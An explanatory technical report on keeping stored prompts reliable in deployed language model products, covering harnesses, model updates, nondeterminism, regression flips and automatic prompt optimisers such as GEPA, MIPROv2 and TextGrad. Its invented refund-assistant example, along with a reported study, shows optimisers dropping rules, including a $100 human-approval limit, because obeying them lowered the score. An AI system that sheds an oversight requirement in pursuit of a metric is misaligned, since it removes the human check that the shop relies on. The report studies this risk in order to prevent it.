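# Reliability of stored prompts in deployed language model systems: automatic optimisation, model updates and testing

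## What is a stored prompt, and what does testing one establish?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies build customer assistants, coding tools and search products on such models, mostly without training their own. They write instructions, save them, and send them to a provider's model with every request. The saved text, including any worked examples, is the product's stored prompt, which many vendors call the system prompt. Developers try it on some test cases, fix what goes wrong, and release it.

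Prompts and models keep changing after release. Optimising programs rewrite prompts to raise a score, some agents edit their own instructions while they run, and providers replace the underlying model every few months. Whether the tested behaviour persists through these changes depends first on what the test established, and passing a test establishes less than it appears to.

Stored prompts are long and look more like configuration files than statements of values. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) examines 407 of them from 62 vendors, mostly from public collections of leaks and reconstructions. Prompts for chat assistants averaged about 5,600 words. A simple classifier assigned 58% of the words in the collection to rules about tools and protocols and about 5% to safety policy. These shares are rough, because the classifier was right on only 35 of 48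 passages in a check.

Take an online shop with a refund assistant. Customers write in, the assistant consults the shop's refund policy, and the shop's software acts on the reply. The stored prompt contains four rules:

1. Answer only in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read.
2. Cite the policy paragraph behind the answer.
3. Answer "not covered" when the policy has no paragraph on the case.
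4. Never promise more than $100 without a human's approval.

Each rule states a requirement, a property that the output must have. Breaking one can cost money. Air Canada's support chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal held the airline to it. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) blames this case on missing evaluation.

### From stored prompt to request

Suppose a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The harness, which is the code around the model, builds a request that contains much more than that message. It loads the stored prompt and fills in any blanks, such as today's date. It searches the policy for paragraphs on damaged goods and adds what it finds, a step called retrieval. It then adds the customer's message and descriptions of the tools the model may call, such as an order lookup. If the model replies with a tool call, the harness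 runs the tool and sends the conversation back with the result. When the model returns a final answer, the harness parses the JSON and passes it to the refund system. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide compares the developer's instructions to a function definition and the user's message to the function's arguments.

The provider may add its own text. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, when a request includes tools, Anthropic builds a new system prompt in a fixed order: a line introducing the tools, formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the developer's own prompt, and the tool configuration. An engineer who edits the order lookup tool's description therefore changes the text around the four refund rules without opening the file that holds them.

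Harnesses can also swap the prompt itself. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that one of them, OpenCode, chooses from nine base prompts by checking the model's name for strings such as "claude" or "gpt-". Changing the model name in OpenCode may therefore change the instructions too.

A stored prompt is readable text, separate from the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training sets. It belongs to one product, and anybody with access can change it in a minute. The provider of a commercial model holds the weights, uses the same ones to serve many customers, and needs a training run to change them.

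The difference between a stored prompt and program code matters more for testing. A line of code that blocks refunds above $100 blocks all of them, and a programmer can confirm this by reading it. The same rule written as an English sentence in a prompt only makes compliance likely. Dingler argues that because nobody can derive a prompt's behaviour by reading it, its contract has to be statistical, such as a requirement that at least 95% of outputs on a reference set parse. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its hosted prompt storage for 30 November 2026 and directs developers to move the text into their application code. This move gives prompts version history and code review, but the model is still only likely to follow them.

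### What a passing test belongs to

Send the same request twice and the replies may differ, so the thing under test is a probability distribution over outputs:

$$y \sim P_c(y \mid p, x), \qquad c = (m, s, L, h)$$

Here *p* is the stored prompt, *x* the customer's input and *y* the output. The configuration *c* consists of the model snapshot *m* (a fixed, dated version of a model), the sampling settings *s*, the output limit *L* and the harness *h*, including its retrieval. For a given requirement, let *r*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. A test then estimates

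$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_c(\cdot \mid p, x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

where *D* is the mix of inputs from which the test cases come. In words, *R* is the share of cases in which the assistant meets the rule, averaged over inputs like those in the test and over the luck of each reply. Change any symbol on the right-hand side and *R* can change.

A new model snapshot replaces the distribution of outputs for every prompt and input at once. OpenAI warns that snapshots within one model family can produce different results and recommends that developers pin their products to a specific snapshot.

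Temperature is the best-known sampling setting. A model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) by weighted chance, and a low temperature favours the likeliest choice. At zero the model should always take the likeliest token, but replies can still vary. *GYROval* (2026) recounts that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one request 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open-weight model and got 80 different replies. The cause is probably that servers process many customers' requests in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size can change the order of the arithmetic, which slightly changes the tokens' probabilities. Special software made all 1,000 replies identical, but hosted services do not guarantee this. Some current models do not let users control temperature. Claude Opus 5 rejects any non-default temperature with an error, according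 to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, and *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it.

The output limit can become too small when a model starts to reason before it answers. Anthropic counts the reasoning and the visible reply against the same limit, and Claude Opus 5 reasons by default, whereas Opus 4.8 did not. A limit that once left ample room for the refund assistant's JSON could now cut it off before the closing brace, and the answer would fail rule 1 even though its content was right. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports truncated replies in coding agents. With Qwen3.8-27B, 34 attempts in OpenCode ended on a cut-off reply, and 33 of them failed.

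The harness can also fail when it extracts the answer from a good reply. Anthropic warns that code which treats the first block of a reply as the answer breaks on Opus 5, because a reasoning block may come first.

Studies disagree about how much harnesses matter in general. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists large gaps. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on 45 hard software repairs, and included a control that most such comparisons lack, a rerun with nothing changed. Swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the original harness. Swapping the model changed 26%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the harness had little effect, explaining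 0.3% of the variance in success across three models and three harnesses.

So some of the older gaps are probably noise, but not all are, because Liu and Han also found that OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on one model and led one of them by 14 on another. A developer cannot tell from the average over models whether a particular pairing of model and harness performs badly. The harnesses were also mature products, whereas a team's home-made parser has seen far less use.

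*R* applies only to inputs like those tested. If every test case was a short English message about a single item, *R* does not cover a customer who pastes in a ten-page complaint. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance* that a correct final answer from a system that uses retrieval does not confirm that the search found the right document. An assistant that guesses the usual 30-day return period passes the test but gives the wrong answer once the policy changes.

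### New violations and repairs

Suppose the refund assistant sometimes adds a friendly sentence before its JSON, and a developer rewords the prompt to stop it. Ten test cases, invented here and each checked against one rule for simplicity, might come out like this:

| Item | Customer's case | Rule checked | Old prompt | New prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cracked kettle, $60 | JSON only | broken | met | repair |
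| 2 | Unopened headphones, day 12 | Cite paragraph | met | met | – |
| 3 | Half-spent gift card | "Not covered" | met | met | – |
| 4 | Laptop dead on arrival, $900 | $100 limit | met | broken | new violation |
| 5 | Shoes and a belt in one message | JSON only | broken | met | repair |
| 6 | Late delivery, $15 | Cite paragraph | met | met | – |
| 7 | Coat chewed by a dog | "Not covered" | met | broken | new violation |
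| 8 | Sofa with a torn seam, $450 | $100 limit | met | met | – |
| 9 | Shirt in the wrong colour, $35 | JSON only | met | met | – |
| 10 | Opened software licence | Cite paragraph | met | met | – |

Both prompts score 8 out of 10. A new violation is an item on which the old version met a requirement and the new version breaks it; a repair is the reverse. With *V* new violations and *F* repairs among *N* items,

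$$\text{net regression} = \frac{V - F}{N} = \frac{2 - 2}{10} = 0$$

Net regression always equals the old average score minus the new one, because the items that did not flip cancel out, so a developer who has both averages learns nothing new from it. The developer has to keep the results for each item and count *V* separately to learn that the assistant now promises $900 on its own authority, an error that two tidier JSON replies do not offset.

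The idea comes from image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) called the two kinds of change negative and positive flips and measured the negative flip rate, which is *V*/*N* with "correct label" as the only requirement. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the measure to language systems. In updates of large language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips where the average gain was smaller, so an unchanged average score is poor evidence that an update broke nothing.

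Some flips are due to chance, though. If an item meets its requirement with probability *q* on any one run, two independent runs of the same prompt disagree on it with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.9 that is 18%, so ten such items would show nearly two flips on average. The 13% that Liu and Han measured on reruns is this effect. With only one run per prompt, the table above could not separate the effect of the rewording from chance. That would take a large enough sample of cases and repeats.

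### How far wording moves the results

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that changing only the formatting of prompts that contained a few examples could shift LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. How well a format worked on one model only weakly predicted how well it would work on another.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats. A common scoring method for multiple choice compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without using a written reply. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on one science test ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28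 points. When a judge (a second language model that grades the first one's outputs) compared written replies with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

This is good evidence about averages but weaker evidence about single cases. Human graders in the same study found that 73% of questions kept the same verdict under all 12 templates. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The argument also does not apply to every requirement. Strict matching can mark a correct exam answer wrong because of its format, but the refund assistant's JSON goes to a program that is just as strict, and a polite sentence before the opening brace breaks rule 1 whatever it means.

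Newer models are still sensitive to surface changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, split words, stray punctuation and paraphrases that kept the correct answer the same. Over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. Stronger models have since replaced both. Letting Opus 4.5 reason step by step only slightly reduced its average loss under the most damaging changes, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

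The same study split the variance of correctness *Y* into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{item}}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{item}]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{item}}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{item})\big]$$

The first term reflects differences in difficulty between questions. The second reflects changes in whether a model answers the same question correctly when the question's surface form changes. It made up more than a quarter of the total for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so ordinary variation between runs inflates that share.

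Rewording a prompt barely changes some behaviour. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 dilemmas in original and paraphrased wording. In one dilemma, a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour are both caught in the rain. Paraphrasing caused no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first. However, every paraphrase had first passed a check that it kept the meaning and constraints of the task. A rewrite of the refund prompt that dropped one of its four rules would have failed that check.

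## How do automatic optimisers rewrite a prompt?

A developer who rewords the refund prompt by hand tries a new sentence, reruns some test cases and keeps the sentence if the results improve. A prompt optimiser is a program that repeats this many times, with a language model writing the new versions. The developer supplies an initial prompt, a set of cases and a target metric, which is the score to raise. The program then works in a loop:

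1. Run a version of the prompt on some of the cases.
2. Score the outputs with the target metric.
3. Have a language model write a new version.
4. Run and score the new version.
5. Keep the new version if it scores higher, and otherwise discard it.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the version with the highest score. In the notation used for *R* above, it searches for

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu(x_i, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim P_c(\cdot \mid p, x_i)$$

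where μ is the target metric. It stands where the requirement *r* stood in *R*. If μ measures only one of the refund assistant's four rules, the other three do not count towards which version wins.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) explains why this search is hard. A prompt can be any string of text, and the metric usually scores only the final output, even when the system contains several prompts. Without access to the model's weights, developers cannot calculate which change to the text would raise the score. They also typically have few test cases and can run them only a limited number of times. Optimisers therefore differ mainly in how they propose new text and how they use the limited test runs.

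APE (2022) had a language model generate candidate instructions from example inputs and outputs. ProTeGi (2023) added written criticism of a prompt's errors, and OPRO (2023) showed the model its earlier instructions with their scores and asked for a better one. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) trace today's tools back to these methods. DSPy, a programming library, made the approach routine by treating a program's instructions and worked examples as settings that software can tune towards any metric.

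### MIPROv2: choosing among combinations

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced MIPRO, and DSPy now ships its successor, MIPROv2. DSPy describes three steps.

First, MIPROv2 collects worked examples by running the existing system on training cases and keeping the input and output of those that score well enough on the target metric. If that metric measures only whether the refund decision was right, a reply that makes the right decision but breaks rule 2 by omitting the citation can enter the prompt as a worked example.

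Next, a language model writes candidate instructions. It receives a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, the worked examples and a randomly chosen tip such as "be concise".

The last step searches for the best combination of instructions and examples. With 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of examples per prompt, a system with one prompt has 324 combinations, and a system with two prompts has more than 100,000. MIPROv2 tests only some of them, using a statistical model to predict each combination's score. In each trial, it picks a promising combination, scores it on 35 cases by default and updates the predictions. Every five trials, it runs the combination with the best average so far on the full validation set, the cases reserved for comparing candidates. It then selects the combination that scored highest on the full set.

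MIPRO beat the methods it was compared with on five of seven programs running on Llama 3 8B, by up to 13% in accuracy. Worked examples often brought the largest gains, but instructions mattered more on tasks with conditional rules, such as applying a refund policy. The search cannot improve the candidate instructions, so if they all omit the $100 limit, no combination will restore it.

### TextGrad: passing criticism backwards

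A neural network learns by backpropagation: software measures the error at the output and works backwards to calculate how each internal number should change. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, imitate this with written comments in place of numbers. For the refund assistant, one update would go as follows:

1. The assistant replies to a customer.
2. An evaluator, such as a judge, criticises the reply.
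3. A language model receives the prompt, the reply and the criticism, and explains how the prompt should change.
4. A further call rewrites the prompt to incorporate that explanation.

If a separate model call writes the search query used to find the policy, TextGrad passes the criticism back from the reply to the query, and then to the prompt that produced the query. When it runs several cases together, it joins their criticisms before rewriting the prompt.

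"Gradient" is only a metaphor here, and following the criticism is not guaranteed to help. The program used in the experiments on prompts therefore ran each new prompt on a validation set and kept it only if the score had improved. It did this after each of 12 rounds, in which GPT-4o criticised the weaker GPT-3.5's work on three cases. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects and from 72.9% to 81.1% on school mathematics.

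The object-counting prompt also lost a detail during optimisation. The initial version required the answer, in a fixed format, on the last line of the reply. The optimised version keeps the format but no longer mentions the last line. This omission did not lower the test score because the scorer compared only the final number in the reply with the correct one. A harness that reads only the last line could miss the answer.

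### GEPA: a pool of specialists

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine written criticism with an evolving pool of prompts. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. The pool starts with the initial prompt alone, and each round has five steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on a small batch of training cases, three in the published experiments, and save the full record: inputs, reasoning, tool calls, outputs and any text that the scorer produced, such as an error message.
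3. Give the prompt and these records to a language model, the reflection model, which diagnoses the failures and writes a new version.
4. Run the new version on the same batch, and discard it unless the score rises.
5. Run a surviving version on the full validation set and add it to the pool.

In a system with several prompts, the optimiser changes one prompt per round, taking them in turn. An optional operation called merge combines prompts from two successful branches.

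GEPA differs from a simple climb mainly in how it picks a prompt in step 1. For each validation case, it notes which prompts have achieved the best score so far. It removes any prompt if another is at least as good on every case and better on some. It then draws from the rest at random, favouring prompts that lead on many cases. A refund prompt that gets 35 of 50 cases right can therefore stay in the pool beside one that gets 40, if it gets gift card cases right that the other gets wrong. Later rewrites can build on either prompt, and GEPA uses average score only to make the final choice.

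Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with a small open model, Qwen3 8B. It raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always rewriting the current best prompt raised it by only 6.1 points, because the search tended to get stuck after an early success.

Step 4 is a weak filter, however. Suppose a rewrite changes nothing of importance, so that each of three cases has a 70% chance of passing under the old version and under the new one. If all three pass under the old version, no rewrite follows, as Zhou and Cheng point out. A rewrite therefore happens only after at least one failure, some of which are bad luck. The chance that the new version then scores higher is

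$$\frac{P(\text{new} > \text{old})}{P(\text{old} \le 2)} = \frac{0.326}{0.657} \approx 0.50$$

Half of these useless rewrites would pass. The full validation run is a better test, but it is noisy too. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) reports that an unchanged mathematics prompt, scored twice on the same 45 problems, produced five fewer correct answers the second time.

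GEPA's prompts also tend to grow. By default, it instructs the reflection model to find all niche, domain-specific facts in the records and include them in the new prompt. In one search system, a single sentence of instructions became a page of advice, including a sample query about the population of Madeira. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a prompt for a terminal agent grew from 5 lines to 103 after one phase of optimisation and to 195 after another. The added text consisted of lessons named after individual training tasks, and some of it appeared to be hardcoded from those tasks.

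### GEPA's reported results

The February 2026 version of the GEPA paper compares the method with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B:

| Benchmark | Task | Initial prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
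| IFBench | Obeying constraints on the output | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | Finding documents to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | Getting outside help without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

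GEPA beat reinforcement learning by about 6 points on average and by 19 on HotpotQA, but lost by 6 on AIME. AIME has only 30 questions, each run five times, so that loss amounts to about two questions. GEPA's smallest gain was 1.7 points on IFBench, whose tasks are the closest to the refund assistant's format rules. MIPROv2 scored below the initial prompt on three of the six benchmarks, so optimisation can lower the score on new cases.

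On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average benchmark score from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 59.1 for TextGrad. The paper's headline claim that GEPA beats MIPROv2 by more than 10 points holds only on some benchmarks. The average lead was 7.0 points on Qwen3 8B and 6.5 on GPT-4.1 mini.

The paper also reports that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO, where a run means executing the system on one case and scoring it. That figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 runs GEPA made before finding its best prompt. In total, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per benchmark, with an average of 3,936. GRPO used 24,000 on each, about six times GEPA's average. Most of GEPA's runs were for validation. Zhou and Cheng reduce the number of validation runs by building a pool of 100 prompts using only small-batch tests, then fully validating just 20 of them.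 At least one of their two variants scored highest in seven of ten comparisons, which included GEPA with 30 full validations.

GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which consist mostly of worked examples. The paper is inconsistent about the typical reduction, giving "33% shorter" in one place and less than 33% of the size in another. GEPA's prompts are often longer than those people write. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions prompts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and explains that GEPA does not optimise for brevity unless the metric penalises length.

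### Two rounds on the refund assistant

Suppose the shop runs GEPA on its refund prompt. It has a few hundred old cases, each with the decision that a human agent made. The target metric gives one point if the reply parses as JSON and its decision matches the human's, and zero otherwise. Two invented rounds might go like this:

| Step | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt picked | Initial prompt | Version A |
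| Failed case in the record | Blender with a burnt-out motor, $80 | Laptop dead on arrival, $900 |
| Assistant's reply | "Happy to help!", then correct JSON | JSON with the decision "needs approval" |
| Written feedback | Parser failed: text before the opening brace | Expected "refund", got "needs approval" |
| Reflection model's criticism | Rule 1 does not clearly forbid a greeting | The assistant defers cases that the policy settles |
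| Edit | Adds "Begin the reply with the opening brace" | Replaces rule 4 with "Decide every case that the policy covers" |
| Score on the batch | 2 of 3, then 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, then 3 of 3 |
| Score on validation | 36 of 50, then 40 of 50 | 40 of 50, then 43 of 50 |
| Decision | Accept as version A | Accept as version B |

The first edit fixes a real fault, but the second removes the $100 limit. The human agents who made the old decisions were allowed to approve a $900 refund, so the correct label for that case was "refund", and the assistant lost a point for obeying rule 4. Every step worked as designed, and the search would return version B if it stopped here.

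Edits of this kind occur in practice. Google's *Optimize agents* includes sample instructions that require an agent to treat questions about "good" and "bad" numbers as objective when they concern prime numbers, and not to claim that it can't answer them. The edit in round 2 is broader because it covers every case in the policy rather than one kind of question.

### Where a requirement can enter the loop

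A developer can bring the $100 limit into the loop at four points, each with a different effect.

The target metric has the broadest influence, because it affects which rewrites GEPA keeps, which prompts it builds on and which one it returns. In the haiku example in DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, the metric checks eight conditions, including syllable counts and the absence of first-person pronouns. GEPA turned a one-sentence prompt into detailed instructions that covered these conditions, and the score rose from 78.1% to 90.1%.

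Gains on one requirement can still offset losses on another in the score. If correct decisions make up 80% of the metric and the $100 limit 20%, a gain of 5 points on decisions offsets a loss of 20 points on the limit. Giving zero to any reply that breaks the limit prevents this within a single case, but fixing two other cases still outweighs one reply that breaks it. The tool may also restrict what developers can measure. Google Cloud's *Data-driven prompt optimizer* accepts several standard metrics but only one custom metric at a time, so a shop would have to combine its own rules in a single function.

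Written feedback affects only what the reflection model proposes. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, the metric can return a comment with the score, and the comment is copied word for word into the reflection model's prompt. A comment such as "no policy paragraph cited" may well lead to a better rewrite, but a rewrite that doesn't address it can still pass if the score rises. By default, DSPy drops cases with a perfect score from the batch that the reflection model reads. If a reply gets full marks for its decision, a comment about its missing citation never reaches the reflection model. Zhou and Cheng's method can include successful replies in the batch with the failures, as examples of behaviour to preserve.

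The third entry point is the instructions given to the proposer, the model that writes new versions of the prompt. A developer can tell the proposer to copy rule 4 unchanged into every version. DSPy allows a custom proposer for such constraints, and TextGrad accepts them in plain language, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that models follow constraints less reliably as more are added. A program can check that the rule is still there word for word, but a new sentence elsewhere in the prompt may still override it.

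Of the four, only the acceptance rule can make a requirement absolute. The developer could run every new version on 20 cases worth more than $100 and reject it if it promises a refund in any of them, however high its score. Passing would not prove that the limit always holds, but version B would fail. The published versions of MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA do not include such a check and decide what to accept using the target metric alone.

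The GEPA project recommends stating all the ground rules of the task in the initial prompt, which gives the proposer something to preserve. The proposer may still fail to preserve them, as happened with the refund assistant's initial prompt.

A requirement that enters at none of the four points survives only if the proposer happens to keep it. If obeying it doesn't change the score, the optimiser has no basis for preferring a version with the rule to one without it. If obeying it lowers the score, as the $100 limit did, the search favours versions that drop it. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) includes a mild case. GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 85.2% to 90.8% with a prompt that told the model to output only the final boxed answer. The average output shrank from 1,104 tokens to 727. Explanations earned no credit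 on the benchmark, so omitting them only saved tokens there, but a tutoring product using the same prompt would lose the explanations its students need.

### Who uses these tools

Mainstream developer platforms now include prompt optimisers. Google Cloud's *Optimize agent prompts* documents a command, `adk optimize`, that applies GEPA to an agent's root system instructions and evaluates them against the developer's test suite. Comet, whose Opik software monitors language model applications, offers several optimisers, including GEPA, that can also tune tools and agent workflows.

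GEPA's *Showcase* lists companies that use it. Dropbox tuned the prompt that rates search results in its Dash product, and malformed JSON from one small model fell from 40% of outputs to under 3%. The bank Nubank tuned the prompts of judges that grade its customer support agents, and Microsoft's AI team tuned a judge that filters training data for a new model. At Instacart, a shopping assistant passed 77.1% of quality checks when each part was tuned separately and 84.7% when the parts were tuned together. According to DSPy, Shopify moved a task from GPT-5 to a small Qwen model, which made it about 75 times cheaper and twice as reliable.

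The page is good evidence that companies use GEPA but poor evidence of how often it helps, because it invites users to submit success stories. The Dropbox, Nubank and Microsoft prompts also all produce ratings that developers can compare with human labels. A target metric can capture nearly everything that matters about a rating, but much less of what matters about a reply to a customer, which must satisfy several rules at once.

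The GEPA project also describes an emerging pattern for products in use, in which developers deploy the optimised system, collect user feedback, run GEPA again and deploy the result. If each run starts from the version in production, the initial prompt is machine-written from the second cycle onwards, and perhaps nobody has tested it against all four rules.

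## Do optimised prompts keep the requirements that the score ignores?

In the invented refund example, the optimiser dropped the $100 limit because obeying it lowered the score. Many requirements don't affect the score, and it is less obvious whether an optimiser keeps those. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on three public tasks and checked every test reply against rules that the initial prompt stated but the target metric did not measure.

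### How the study worked

Han and Kim preregistered the study by fixing the hypotheses, measures, statistical tests and stopping rules before the main runs. They recorded these in a tagged version in their own code repository, which is a weaker record than a deposit with an outside registry.

Two of the tasks were question answering. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from several paragraphs, and SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a single passage. The target metric for both was exact match, the share of answerable questions on which the model's answer equals the reference answer. The third task, IFEval, consists of instructions that a program can check. The initial prompt for the question-answering tasks also stated these requirements, which code checked without any judge:

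| Requirement | What the prompt demanded | What the code checked |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One JSON object and nothing else | The whole reply parses as JSON with exactly the right keys |
| Citation (HotpotQA only) | Titles of the supporting paragraphs | Every cited title occurs in the input; answerable questions have at least one |
| Abstention | "UNANSWERABLE" if the context lacks the information | Unanswerable questions get that answer |
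| Length | An answer of at most 20 words | Word count |

The first three closely resemble the refund assistant's rules on JSON, citations and "not covered".

Han and Kim gave the optimisers only answerable questions, 100 for training and 150 for validation, but included unanswerable ones in the test sets. The HotpotQA test set had 300 answerable questions and 150 from which they had removed the supporting paragraphs. A prompt that made the model guess every time would therefore have lost no points during optimisation but failed badly in the test.

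Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions at temperature zero, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the new prompts. Each optimiser ran three times per task. It could change only the instruction text and call Haiku at most 500 times per run. On the question-answering tasks, replies could have at most 200 tokens during both optimisation and the test.

The format check was strict, but for the rest of the scoring the code used the first JSON object it found anywhere in the reply. A reply with no JSON object scored zero on exact match and counted as breaking every other requirement that applied to the question.

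Han and Kim wrote down four hypotheses:

1. For each optimiser, at least one requirement shows a net regression whose 95% confidence interval lies above zero.
2. New violations are more frequent than between two runs of the unchanged initial prompt.
3. A gate, meaning a check that a new prompt must pass before acceptance, at least halves the new violations and costs no more than one point on the target metric.
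4. Regressions concentrate in prompts that have lost the requirement's key phrase. They labelled this one exploratory.

### The first result

On HotpotQA, exact match rose from 19.3% to 53.6% with GEPA, 51.7% with TextGrad and 40.6% with MIPROv2, but citation validity showed a net regression of 22.3 points with GEPA, 10.7 with TextGrad and 41.6 with MIPROv2. Compliance with the abstention and answer length requirements also fell. A second run of the initial prompt produced new violations on at most 0.7% of items, so chance cannot explain losses of this size.

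The other tasks showed little harm. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 35.0% to between 72.0% and 78.0%, and abstention improved by 2.0 to 5.7 points. On IFEval, the initial prompt already scored 90.8%, and optimisation barely changed that score. A few groups of IFEval instructions formally met the criterion for regression because a single item flipped in all three runs, but Han and Kim do not treat these cases as evidence of regression.

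By the preregistered definitions, the first hypothesis held for all three optimisers and the second held on HotpotQA. But Han and Kim noticed that violations of the citation, abstention and length rules rose and fell together from run to run. That would be odd if the optimised prompts had reduced compliance with each rule independently, so they looked for a common cause.

### What the output limit did

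Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 came from replies without any usable JSON. The code found no JSON in 0.7% of HotpotQA replies under the initial prompt, compared with 13.9% to 47.0% under the optimised prompts, depending on the optimiser. The new prompts had led Haiku to reason in prose before writing the JSON, and the 200-token limit cut off the reply before the answer was complete. Han and Kim did not record why replies stopped, but all 1,629 unparseable replies in the study were exactly 200 tokens long.

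If the limit cut off the refund assistant's reply about the chewed coat in this way, a report that lists failures by rule would show a format error, a missing citation and a missing "not covered", even though the cut-off caused all three.

Han and Kim reran the same HotpotQA prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else. Positive net regressions mean more violations than under the initial prompt:

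| HotpotQA measure | Limit | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies without usable JSON | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Net regression, citation | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Net regression, abstention | 200 | – | 18.9 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
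| | 1,024 | – | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Net regression, length | 200 | – | 26.6 | 46.1 | 13.6 |
| | 1,024 | – | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

When the limit was raised from 200 to 1,024 tokens, the content regressions almost disappeared, and citations became slightly better than before. MIPROv2 went from the least accurate of the three optimisers to the most accurate. A developer who compared them at 200 tokens would have picked a less accurate one for a product that allows 1,024.

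The 200-token limit did the most harm on unanswerable questions. With GEPA's prompts, Haiku correctly abstained on 87.8% of them at 1,024 tokens but on only 32.7% at 200. The smaller limit thus ruined about 55% of the replies to these questions, twice the rate for the whole test set. The training and validation sets contained no unanswerable questions, so the score that guided the search understated how many replies the limit would ruin.

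One violation remained at 1,024 tokens. Under the optimised prompts, Haiku wrote reasoning before the JSON in 25.7% to 62.2% of replies, against 2.7% under the initial prompt, even though the rule was still "JSON and nothing else". Replies under the initial prompt broke this rule even more often (90.4%), but mostly by wrapping the JSON in a code fence, a pair of marker lines that a parser can easily strip. Reasoning is harder to handle because a strict parser rejects it and a tolerant parser copes only if the output limit is generous. The longest tenth of replies had at least 85 tokens under the initial prompt and at least 235 to 355 under the optimised ones, and the extra length also makes each request slower and more expensive.

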